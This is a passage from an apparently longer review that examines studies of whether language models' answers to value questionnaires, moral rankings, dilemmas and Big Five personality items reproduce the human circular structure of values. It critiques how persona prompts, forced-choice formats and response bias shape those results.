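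A model can rank values much as humans do without matching the human map, because the ranking depends on average scores, while the map depends on which scores rise and fall together. When Gemini answered under 300 different names at temperature 0, its ranking of the nineteen values correlated with the human ranking at about 0.83, but its map had a mismatch of 0.71.

### Answers without a persona

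Under the basic prompt, the answers hardly varied from run to run, and the models sometimes gave inconsistent ratings to items that measure the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, while people rank it sixteenth, and it ranked caring for people close to oneself eighteenth, while people rank it first. Rozen and colleagues concluded in an early version of the paper that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities. The inconsistent ratings support this for the models they tested. The poor maps are weaker evidence, because nearly identical answers cannot produce a circle.

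Pooling several models can give more variation. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the same 57 items to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. They assigned no value, and asked each model how well each statement matched the personality its creators had wanted it to have. They then centred the scores and correlated the ten basic values across all 40 runs. They found several strong negative correlations, and concluded from these that the pattern was similar to Schwartz's.

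The next table shows their published correlations, averaged by the number of steps between two values on the circle, alongside the correlations that a perfect, evenly spaced circle would give.

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 40 runs | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Perfect circle | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

Neighbouring values have the highest average correlation and opposite values the lowest, but the average does not fall steadily in between. Some neighbours correlate clearly negatively, such as stimulation and self-direction (−0.47) and conformity and security (−0.46), while achievement and benevolence, which are opposites, correlate positively (0.26). One of the negative correlations that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues count in favour of the theory is between benevolence and conformity (−0.55), which are only two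 steps apart on the circle.

I would not draw a strong conclusion from this, because the 40 runs come from only four models. A discriminant analysis in the same paper separated the four very clearly, so most of the variation is between models, and four models are too few to establish or refute a circle of ten values.

Pooling newer models would help even less, because their answers are so similar. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the 40-item questionnaire to ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, with five prompt wordings and ten shuffled runs of each. Every pair of models correlated above 0.85, except those with Gemini, whose profile correlated with the others at 0.70 on average. Among the 47 people in the same study, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

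The profile the models share only partly resembles a wave around the circle. The models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence, which are neighbours, and gave low scores to power and achievement on the far side, but they also scored tradition low, although it is next to benevolence. The average human profile has the same features and correlated with the average model profile at 0.91. It also fits a wave poorly. If the nineteen values are evenly spaced, a single wave explains only about a third of the variance in the average human scores that Rozen and colleagues list, compared with 11 per cent for random numbers. A model could therefore reproduce typical survey answers without trading any value off against another.

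### Why assigning values produces a circle

To learn why the value anchor worked so well, Rozen and colleagues examined how a model scored the other eighteen values. They rotated each profile to put the assigned value at position zero, then averaged the profiles over all nineteen assigned values. Each value appears once in every position, so differences in general popularity cancel out. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the result resembled a sine wave. The assigned value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and values on the opposite side of the circle lowest.

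Such a wave is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that a persona with an assigned value at angle φ rates the value at angle θ as

score = m + A · cos(θ − φ)

where m is the usual rating of that value and A is the height of the wave. If the assigned values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across personas is exactly the cosine of the angle between them. That is a perfect circle with full bipolar opposition.

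Now suppose the researcher assigns power to half the personas and its opposite, universalism, to the other half. The model follows the same formula as before, but any two values now correlate at 1 or −1 (leaving aside values exactly halfway between power and universalism), so the map shrinks to two points. Whether the wave in the model's answers shows up as a circle therefore depends on the researcher's choice of personas.

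The main objection to treating the result as evidence about a model's own values is that the model may be imitating a person who holds the value named in the prompt. Rozen and colleagues reply that the prompt names only one value and gives no instructions about the rest, so the human-like correlations must come from the model. They are right that the model is not just repeating the prompt. But a psychologist who filled in the questionnaire as a devoted rule-follower would also give low ratings to excitement, and those ratings would reflect the psychologist's knowledge of rule-followers rather than the psychologist's own values. The experiment is good evidence that these models have learned how human values are structured and can imitate people whose values fit that structure. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, makes the same distinction and describes the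 finding as one about "the model-under-prompt".

The objection applies less to the name, demographic and generated-persona prompts, because the researchers did not choose positions on the circle for them. Where the answers to these prompts come close to the human map, the associations between values and kinds of people must come from the model. These results are therefore better evidence that a model can simulate a varied population, but they do not show how it behaves without a persona.

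Rozen and colleagues report that they centred the scores, subtracting each run's average, before ranking the values, but not whether they did so before correlating them. This could matter when a model gives many values the top rating. In GPT-4's answers under different names at temperature 0, five values tied exactly for first place: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and universalism-concern. GPT-4 most likely gave all five a 6 in every run. Raw scores that never vary have no correlations, but after centring, each of the five would equal 6 minus the average for that run, so they would correlate perfectly and land on the same spot on the map. These values are also close together on the human circle, so a habit of giving top ratings to admirable qualities could improve the match with people.

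Even a close match to the human map does not establish bipolar opposition between values. A persona devoted to power might rate power 6 and universalism 4, and those ratings would fit the wave even though the persona doesn't reject universalism.

### From assigned values to reported behavior

If a model can play someone who values power, its answers about behavior should also change with that value as people's answers do. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested this with seven openly available models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B. The prompts asked the model to imagine being someone who greatly values one of the ten basic values, and gave Schwartz's definition of that value. The models then answered the 40-item value questionnaire and five questionnaires on behavior and personality, with each prompt repeated 100 times. In total, the study asked more than five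 million questions.

They first compared the value maps with human ones, using a similarity score of 1 minus the mismatch. When each of the ten values had an equal share of the simulated population, the scores ran from 0.74 to 0.84, which means mismatches of 0.16 to 0.26. Shuffled maps of ten values average a mismatch of about 0.83. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Averaged over all population mixes, Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.87 and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.82.

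Yehudai and colleagues also tried to make the population more realistic by using the model without an assigned value to represent people with no single dominant value, who are 53 per cent of people by one estimate. The average similarity rose modestly, from 0.79 to 0.83. This does not show that the model's answers form the circle without assigned values. If the unprompted answers are nearly identical, they add one cluster to the data, and the rest of the circle still has to come from the personas with assigned values.

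Another test used yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality. For each of the four value regions, Yehudai and colleagues calculated how often a model agreed with each group of statements, then correlated these rates. Openness correlated negatively with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. When the prompts named a value without defining it, the pattern only partly appeared. Some of the structure therefore seems to depend on the definitions, which is a problem for the reply that the prompt supplies only one value. The definition of conformity, for example, mentions restraining impulses that might harm others or violate social norms, so it also bears on stimulation and benevolence.

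The behavior comparison used two tables of correlations between values and behavior, one from people and one from the simulated population. The figures below are correlations between the two tables, so they measure how similar the patterns are, not whether the effects are equally strong.

| Questionnaire | Human comparison | Average over models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a charity | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
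| Everyday behavior | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five traits | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Choice of charitable cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Helping, sharing and caring | 585 young Italian adults | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

The models agreed with people most on the money game and everyday behavior, and least on charitable causes and helping others, where Llama 3 8B showed no agreement. Perhaps models trained to be helpful describe almost any character as fairly helpful, which would leave little variation for values to explain. The money game result looks strongest but rests on the smallest human sample, 46 students, which gives each human correlation a standard error of about 0.15.

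Yehudai and colleagues measured values and behavior in separate runs, so the correlations between the two reflect differences between prompts. There were only eleven prompts, including one with no assigned value, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of runs, as in Rozen and colleagues' study.

In a variation that comes closer to testing inference, the model saw a completed value questionnaire instead of a description. Average agreement with the human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire (0.68, against 0.66 with the description), while Llama 3 8B fell from 0.51 to 0.18. Some models can evidently work out a character from forty ratings and continue in that role. Yehudai and colleagues present these results as simulation and state that they make no claims about the models' internal psychological states.

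### Scores that assume the circle

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. Each item appeared in 625 contexts that varied the economic, social and other pressures on the respondent, for about 150,000 queries per model.

The World Values Survey does not measure Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues converted its answers into scores for each value. They weighted every item +1, −1 or 0 for each value and added up the weighted answers, both for the models and for about 95,000 human respondents. On these scales, the models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range. Closed models such as GPT-5 were 0.98 from the human average and open models were 0.75 from it, while the average distance between humans was 0.53. Zhang and colleagues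 conclude that models do have values, which form a narrow and idealised "value core".

This may be a fair description of how uniform the models' survey answers are, but it does not test the circle, because the weights alone create relations between values. Suppose that conformity and self-direction each use 40 items and share ten of them, which count toward one value and against the other. If respondents answer every item at random, with equal variance, the two scores will still correlate at −10/40, or −0.25. Items that count toward both values produce a positive correlation. Testing the structure would require subtracting the correlations that the weights produce, or using separate items for each value.

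The converted scores also do not seem to measure quite what Schwartz's questionnaire measures. In the human average, the three highest values are universalism, power and conformity, but universalism and power are opposites on the circle, and people who fill in Schwartz's own questionnaire put power last. GPT-4o and Kimi K2 score highest on stimulation here, but in the study by Huang and colleagues, which included both, the models tested consistently put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first.

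Zhang and colleagues used a targeted prompt to raise the power score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.85, and report that the other values changed little. They present this as a success in steering, but it also bears on the circumplex structure. If power and universalism were opposites in the model, universalism should have fallen, as it does when a model answers as a person who values power. The difference may come from the small model or from the scoring. It may also be that models' answers follow the human structure mainly when they have a person to portray, and that a prompt can otherwise change one value by itself.

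### The newest models

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of answers to a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These appear to be the newest models with published answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. The answers serve as a baseline for a study of dilemmas. One set per model is enough for a profile but not for a correlation map of each model. The study also takes the pairs of opposing values in its dilemmas from Schwartz's circle, so it assumes the circular structure and does not test it.

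The most recent models in the studies that mapped correlations are GPT-OSS and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025, and the maps come from populations with assigned values. So no questionnaire study has tested whether the values of current frontier models form the circle without a persona. Repeating the questionnaire is unlikely to settle this if these models' answers vary as little as those of the models Huang and colleagues tested.

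## Values shown in free text, forced rankings and dilemmas

On a questionnaire, a model can rate every value highly without having to act on any of them. Researchers have therefore also looked for value structure in the advice models write, in how they rank statements against each other, and in what they recommend when two values conflict. These tasks are closer to what models do in use, but someone has to decide which values a piece of text expresses, and a forced ranking makes values compete whether or not the model treats them as opposites.

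### A value system built from models' text

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, drew their list of values from text written by language models instead of starting from Schwartz's list. They adapted the lexical approach from psychology, which assumes that a language has words for the differences that matter to its speakers. They used other models to label the values in the text, then merged labels that meant nearly the same, which left 123 values, from equity to punctuality.

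A model then wrote one advice question for each value, of the kind that asks whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. Thirty-three models answered all 123 questions under 21 different prompts, so there were 693 combinations of model and prompt, which Ye and colleagues treat as subjects. Another model read the answers and scored how far they supported or opposed each value. Finally, a principal component analysis, which finds groups of variables that rise and fall together, gave five factors:

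| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Values with negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | None |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Stability, conformity, safety, comfort, tradition |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | None |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | None |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | None |

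Only the risk-taking factor has two opposing ends, which closely resemble Schwartz's openness and conservation. The social responsibility factor covers more than 40 values, including accuracy, professionalism and personal growth as well as justice. It may partly measure how thorough and well-meaning an answer is, since such an answer expresses many approved values at once. If so, it resembles the average rating in human questionnaires. Ye and colleagues dropped values that did not load clearly on one factor, so the table may understate how many values oppose each other.

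Among the five factors, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Ye and colleagues fitted Browne's circle model to the correlations among the factors and concluded that the value system has a circumplex structure.

This conclusion is too strong. Five factors have only ten correlations between them, and even the simplest version of Browne's model with free spacing estimates ten parameters (four angles, five ζ values and one weight). A model with as many free parameters as correlations can reproduce almost any pattern, so the fitted positions describe the data without testing whether the factors form a circle. The order of the factors is no better as evidence. Five points can be arranged around a circle in only 12 ways, and no theory had predicted which one would appear, because the factors themselves came from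 the data.

Twenty of the 21 prompts tell the model to answer as an AI assistant that desires one of Schwartz's nineteen refined values or the welfare of animals. So 660 of the 693 subjects have an assigned value, and only 33, one for each model, answer as an ordinary helpful assistant. Assigned values spread around the circle are enough to produce a circular structure, as they did with questionnaires. The structure Ye and colleagues found therefore mainly describes how models play assistants with assigned values.

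Ye and colleagues also report on an earlier project, ValueLex, which assigned no values. It asked models to list words for their own value system and varied only settings such as temperature. Ye and colleagues matched the words to Schwartz's values and counted how often they appeared together. Power and achievement went together as expected, but most of the other relations contradicted the circle. Ye and colleagues reasonably blame the method, because words can appear in the same list without being values that anyone holds together. But the two projects differ in how they measured values and in whether they assigned them, and either difference could explain why only one of them found a circle.

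One analysis by Ye and colleagues uses only the ordinary assistant prompt. For 17 models, it compares the five factor scores from the psychological questions with those from requests designed to provoke unsafe answers. They correlate at 0.87 on average, although one small model, Mistral 7B v0.1, reaches only 0.19. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure is consistent. The result shows that most of these models have a stable profile, but it does not show which values rise and fall together.

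### How well the two systems fit

Ye and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare their system with Schwartz's:

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Schwartz's four regions | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| The five new factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |

None of the three systems comes near the usual CFI threshold of about 0.95. The new system has the best CFI but a slightly worse RMSEA than the other two. It also had an advantage because Ye and colleagues derived it from half of the data and tested it on the other half, which came from the same models and prompts. To test Schwartz's system, they matched each of their own values to the Schwartz value nearest in meaning, using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors. If many of these matches were wrong, the fit would be poor whatever the structure of the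 models' values.

The analysis also tests whether the detailed values fall into the expected groups, not whether those groups lie on a circle. The CFI of 0.23 suggests that Schwartz's ten categories are a poor way to sort models' advice, but it isn't evidence against circular order.

A better test is possible with another of their results. They scored the same subjects on Schwartz's ten values and correlated those scores with the five factors. Here are three of the factors, with the values in their order around the circle:

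| Value | Risk-taking | Social responsibility | Self-competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Self-direction | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Universalism | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
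| Security | −0.78 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

The risk-taking column follows the circle closely, rising steadily from power to self-direction and then falling to security. If the values are evenly spaced, a single wave explains 89 per cent of the variance, compared with 22 per cent for random numbers. For social responsibility, a single wave explains 53 per cent.

The opposition between openness and conservation holds up much better than the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Social responsibility correlates negatively with power but not with achievement. Self-competence, the factor closest to achievement, has small positive correlations with both benevolence and universalism. In human surveys, openness and conservation are also the more strongly opposed pair, but the other pair is clearly opposed too.

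The difference may come from the task. A model that gives career advice can recommend both ambition and consideration for colleagues in the same paragraph, and the question does not require it to choose between them. It is harder to recommend both a bold move and a cautious one.

### Which values a text expresses

These results depend on the model that labels the values in the answers. Ye and colleagues' model matches psychologists' judgments about 90 per cent of the time, but this only means that it identifies the same values in a text as human readers do. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Participants rated how similar texts were to their own thoughts, using texts from two datasets in which people or models had labelled the values. If a text expresses tradition, people who value tradition should rate it as more similar to their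 own thoughts than other people do. The expected pattern held for only 5 per cent of the texts sampled from one dataset and 10 per cent from the other.

Han and colleagues therefore built a test that does not rely on labels. It has 520 pairs of a realistic question and a possible answer. On average, 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. An answer counts toward a value if people who hold that value rate it as more similar to their own thoughts than other people do.

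Forty-four models then rated the same answers. Most of them scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. Security and self-direction are exactly opposite each other on the ten-value circle, so a profile with both near the top does not fit the circle well. Tradition also scored low, although it lies between benevolence and conformity on the circle.

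Prompting GPT-4o to hold a particular value gave mixed results. When the prompt assigned universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the assigned value rose more than any other. But when it assigned benevolence, benevolence rose by only 0.11, while security rose by 1.08. Under the circular model, benevolence should have risen most, and security, three steps away, should have fallen slightly. Han and colleagues think that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Benevolence may also have started too high to rise much, but this would not explain why security rose so much.

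### Ranking 140 moral statements

A forced ranking prevents respondents from approving of everything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which respondents place statements in columns of fixed size by how much priority each deserves. The study had 140 moral statements and nine columns, with eight places in each of the outer columns and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people did the task. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the statements from first to last, and a program then filled the columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 sorts.

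Analysis of a Q-sort starts by correlating people with one another, whereas analysis of a value survey correlates items. People who sort the statements similarly form a factor, which represents a shared viewpoint. Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints, which they named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5). They computed an ideal sort for each viewpoint, so every statement has three scores, which serve as its coordinates in a three-dimensional space.

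For each model, they found the three main directions in which its ten runs at one temperature differed. A statement's weights on these directions became its coordinates in the model's own space. They compared the two spaces by Procrustes matching and by correlating the distances between statements in one space with those in the other.

The matches were poor. The best Procrustes correlation was 0.37, for GPT-5.1, equivalent to a mismatch of about 0.86 on the scale used for value maps. Two unrelated sets of 140 points would reach a correlation of roughly 0.12 by chance if they were equally spread in all three dimensions. GPT-5.1 is clearly above that, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 0.07 and 0.04 at the two temperatures, is not. The best correlation between distances was 0.18, for DeepSeek-V3. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the runs varied too little to compute either score.

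However, these scores compare two different kinds of variation. The human space reflects disagreements between people, while a model's space reflects what changes when the same model repeats the task, and there is little reason to expect the two to be similar. A model that reproduced the empathic protection sort perfectly in all ten runs would get no score, because nothing would vary between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs correlate with one another at 0.98 or more, so its score depends on the few statements whose positions change.

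Models' survey answers also vary little. In the World Values Survey study by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 21 representative models gave answers that varied less than those of the least varied human national group.

Comparing a model's average ranking with the ideal sort of the closest human viewpoint is a fairer test of default behavior. Zheng and colleagues report these correlations too, and they are also low, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. But when they rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. These figures are rough, because the rephrased versions had just three runs each, but if a ranking changes this much with the phrasing, the model may have no stable order of priorities to compare with people's.

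The study also provides little evidence about the value circle, because its human reference is a set of three viewpoints. Zheng and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to choose and label the statements, but they did not test whether the human sorts form a circle. The statements would not have suited such a test, because 42 of the 140 are about universalism in the sense of concern for everyone's welfare, one is about hedonism, and none are about stimulation, humility or control over resources. With such gaps, a circle would probably not appear in human data either.

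### Dilemmas between opposed values

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* used ten recent models' questionnaire answers as a baseline. For the dilemmas, Zhang and colleagues chose 12 pairs of opposed values from the circle. Four pairs set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence, and the other eight set self-direction, stimulation or hedonism against a conservation value. They wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one scenario, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help would mean missing the record.

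GPT-4o turned the scenarios into 1,440 questions, including versions with personas and with time pressure. The neutral version asks what the people in the scenario should do and why. For each of the two values in conflict, GPT-4o also rated from 1 to 6 how much an answer's author resembled someone who lives by that value. Its ratings correlated with those of three human raters at 0.75 on average, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, though this is again agreement about what a text seems to express.

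Zhang and colleagues centred the scores. The table shows the averages over the ten models for two pairs of neighbouring values on the circle. The dilemma scores come from the published results for each model, and the questionnaire scores are the dilemma scores minus the reported shift.

| Value | Questionnaire | Dilemmas | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 1.98 | 1.45 | −0.53 |
| Benevolence | 0.98 | 1.62 | +0.64 |
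| Tradition | −0.43 | 0.35 | +0.78 |
| Conformity | 1.40 | 0.41 | −0.99 |

Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while universalism fell in eight and conformity in nine. This seems hard to reconcile with a circle, where neighbouring values should move together. If dilemmas made models lean toward one side of the circle, the shifts would follow a wave around it. Neighbours 36° apart could then differ by at most 0.62 times the wave's amplitude. The shifts of tradition and conformity differ by 1.77, so the amplitude would have to be at least about 2.9. At least one value would then have to shift by 2.7 or more, but the largest average shift Zhang and colleagues report is 0.99.

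So the changes in average scores from questionnaire to dilemma do not follow the arrangement of values around the circle. But such changes cannot refute a circular structure, which describes correlations between values. If every model's tradition score rises by 0.78, all the correlations across models stay the same.

The averages could have shifted because the two tests measure different things under the same names. The questionnaire prompt instructed models to compare each portrait with the guidelines they were trained to follow. One conformity portrait describes a person who thinks people should follow rules at all times, which suits a trained assistant well. The tradition portraits include a person devoted to a religious faith and one who does not ask for more than they have in life. In a dilemma, a model can recommend respecting someone's customs without claiming a religion of its own.

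Neighbouring values in the table are also closer together in the dilemma profile than in the questionnaire profile. The gap between universalism and benevolence shrank from 1.00 to 0.17, and the gap between conformity and tradition shrank from 1.83 to 0.06. In this respect, the dilemma profile fits the circle better. The scenario design may partly explain this, since tradition and conformity face the same three opponents, and universalism and benevolence face the same two.

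Across all ten values, a single wave with its peak near benevolence explains about two thirds of the variance in the average dilemma profile. This is well above the 22 per cent expected by chance, but the same pattern would appear if models simply favoured socially approved values, because universalism and benevolence are neighbours, as are power and achievement. The wave fits openness and conservation less well. Security and self-direction both score far above average in all ten models, as they do in Han and colleagues' results, though the averages for the two values come from partly different scenarios. The neutral question allows an answer to score high on both values, for example by accepting a surveillance programme on condition that courts supervise it.

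### Personas and pressure

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to answer as someone who takes one side of each conflict. A value scored highest when the model spoke for it, lower in the neutral version and lowest when the model spoke for the opposing value. This order held in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. However, the scenarios are built so that the two options exclude each other, and anyone who argues for finishing the race has to argue against stopping to help. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bipolar opposition than it looks.

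Models differed in how far their security scores fell when they switched from speaking for security to speaking for its opponents. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score fell from 2.39 to −0.35, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 2.22 to 1.65. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently still gave weight to safety while arguing for freedom or excitement, so for this model the two were not mutually exclusive, even in a scenario meant to set them against each other.

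In the pressure version, the prompt describes an emergency, requires a binding choice between two options and rules out compromise. Compared with the neutral version, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average. Conformity rose by 0.33 and tradition fell by 0.54, so these two neighbours moved apart again, this time in the opposite direction. The emergency may be the cause, because it gives a reason to want safety and obedience but no reason to care about customs. Zhang and colleagues tried three levels of urgency on Qwen3-Max and found similar shifts at each, but even the mildest version mentions limited time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of being in a hurry.

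Zhang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning. Under pressure, the untuned model's score for power rose by 2.97 and its score for universalism fell by 1.87, as expected of opposing values. In the tuned model, power rose by only 0.77 and universalism hardly changed (+0.07). The comparison covers a single pair of models, and they call it exploratory. Still, a model could plausibly learn the opposition from human text and then partly lose it when trained to be a helpful assistant.

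### What a forced choice can show

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the values in models' advice on everyday dilemmas, states the assumption behind such tests, which is that one can infer an agent's values from its choices when it faces trade-offs. This is reasonable for finding out which values take priority, but not for testing whether values oppose each other, because the format itself creates opposition.

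If each model in a group has to choose between power and universalism in 100 scenarios, its universalism count is 100 minus its power count, so the two counts correlate at exactly −1 across the group. This would happen even if the choices were random. It would also happen if the choice were between benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on the circle. A full ranking has a weaker form of the same problem because the ranks add up to a fixed total, as centred scores do.

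A statement can also rank last without being rejected. In Zheng and colleagues' Q-sort, participants have to place 56 of the 140 statements in the four negative columns, although most people would agree with nearly all of them. The instructions reserve the lowest column for extremely unacceptable principles. Yet in the ideal sort for empathic protection, that column includes the statement that a society which tolerates much hunger and homelessness is failing morally. The 22 people with this viewpoint probably did not find that statement unacceptable, but they had to put something in the column.

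The options in a dilemma may also differ in how socially acceptable they are. Few people would advise an athlete to run past a rival who is having a heart attack, however much they value achievement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem for personality tests with a forced-choice format that matches statements for social desirability, as rated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The options in value dilemmas could be matched in the same way, because otherwise a model's choice may reflect only which answer sounds better.

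Dilemmas between opposed values are also a minority of the dilemmas people face. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), two models named the value behind each side of 200 everyday dilemmas. GPT-5.5 placed the two sides at opposite poles in 57 cases, and the other model did so in 49. Of the 45 possible pairs of Schwartz's ten values, 13 lie in opposed regions if hedonism counts as openness, so drawing pairs at random would give about 58 opposed dilemmas out of 200. The comparison is rough, since some values come up more often than others and the models could answer that no single axis fitted. But if opposed values were the most likely to conflict in daily life, we would expect more opposed dilemmas than chance would give.

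Forced choices could still provide good evidence about the circle. The simplest improvement would be to include neighbouring values as a control. If a persona that speaks for benevolence, a neighbour of universalism, lowers universalism as much as one that speaks for power does, the forced-choice format is causing the drop.

A stronger test would change the importance of one value and then measure choices between other values. Suppose a model answers as someone devoted to power. If its values follow a wave of height A, achievement gains 0.81A and benevolence loses 0.81A, so the model should choose achievement over benevolence more often. Hedonism and conformity are both two steps from power and gain equally, so choices between them should stay the same. The format alone could not produce this pattern, because power is not an option in either choice. Zhang and colleagues came close to such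 a test when they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to live by a single supreme value. The assigned value came first in all 20 cases, but they report only its rank, not how the other nine values changed.

Both of these tests use assigned values, so they would show which values a model can role-play. To measure default behavior, it may be better to avoid forced choice and score every neutral answer on all ten values. The correlations across answers would show whether advice that serves one value also tends to serve its neighbours and neglect its opposite. *Value Faces* (2026) did something similar with people's conversations. After adjusting for differences between participants, it found that correlations fell steadily from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. These correlations fit the circular order, but the negative correlation between opposite values is weak, so a model would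 not need strongly negative correlations to resemble people. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer only on the two values that its scenario set against each other, so their data cannot be used for this comparison.

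## Personality questionnaires: whether models treat opposite items as opposites

Personality questionnaires allow a more direct test of bipolar opposition than value questionnaires, because many include items for both ends of the same trait. A neuroticism scale has forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". If the two ends are opposites, respondents who agree more than others with the first kind of item should agree less with the second. If respondents differ mainly in how readily they agree, those who give high ratings to one kind will also give high ratings to the other.

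Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this idea into a formal test and applied it to 56 language models.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

The test treats each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and random noise. Suppose that answers run from 1 to 5, so the midpoint is 3. Each respondent has a trait level θ on this scale and a bias b, which is positive for someone who leans toward the upper end of the scale whatever the item says. Without noise, a respondent's average answers are:

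forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 6 − θ + b

A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is therefore the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two, which gives

correlation = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

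With a trait variance of 1 and a bias variance of 0.2, the correlation between opposite items is −0.8/1.2, or −0.67. Swapping the two variances gives +0.67. Bias accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the variance, which is 17 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

This is the cosine model with two points 180° apart. The poles correlate at c − a, where c is the share of the variance due to bias and a is the share due to the trait. The test counts all of c as bias. Some psychologists hold that the ends of a trait are partly separate tendencies, and if they are, a respondent who is truly high on both will also look biased.

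For each respondent, the trait estimate is 3 plus half the difference between the same two averages, and the bias estimate is 3 less than half their sum.

### Results for models and people

Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40 to 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a fresh conversation, at temperature 0 and without a persona. The researchers compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people.

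The table shows the correlations between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

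The sign is negative for every trait in people and positive for every trait in models. By the formula above, response bias explains 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models.

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The size of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at between −0.14 and −0.25, and the correlation was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker than those of the open models but still well outside the human range, although ten models are too few for a reliable correlation.

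The median model in the panel had 7.5 billion parameters, so the headline figures mostly describe small models that few people would use for anything important. The proprietary models showed a milder result, which is more relevant to current practice.

Negations are common in reverse-keyed items, but misreading them does not explain the models' correlations. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.

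### How the choice of items produces a profile

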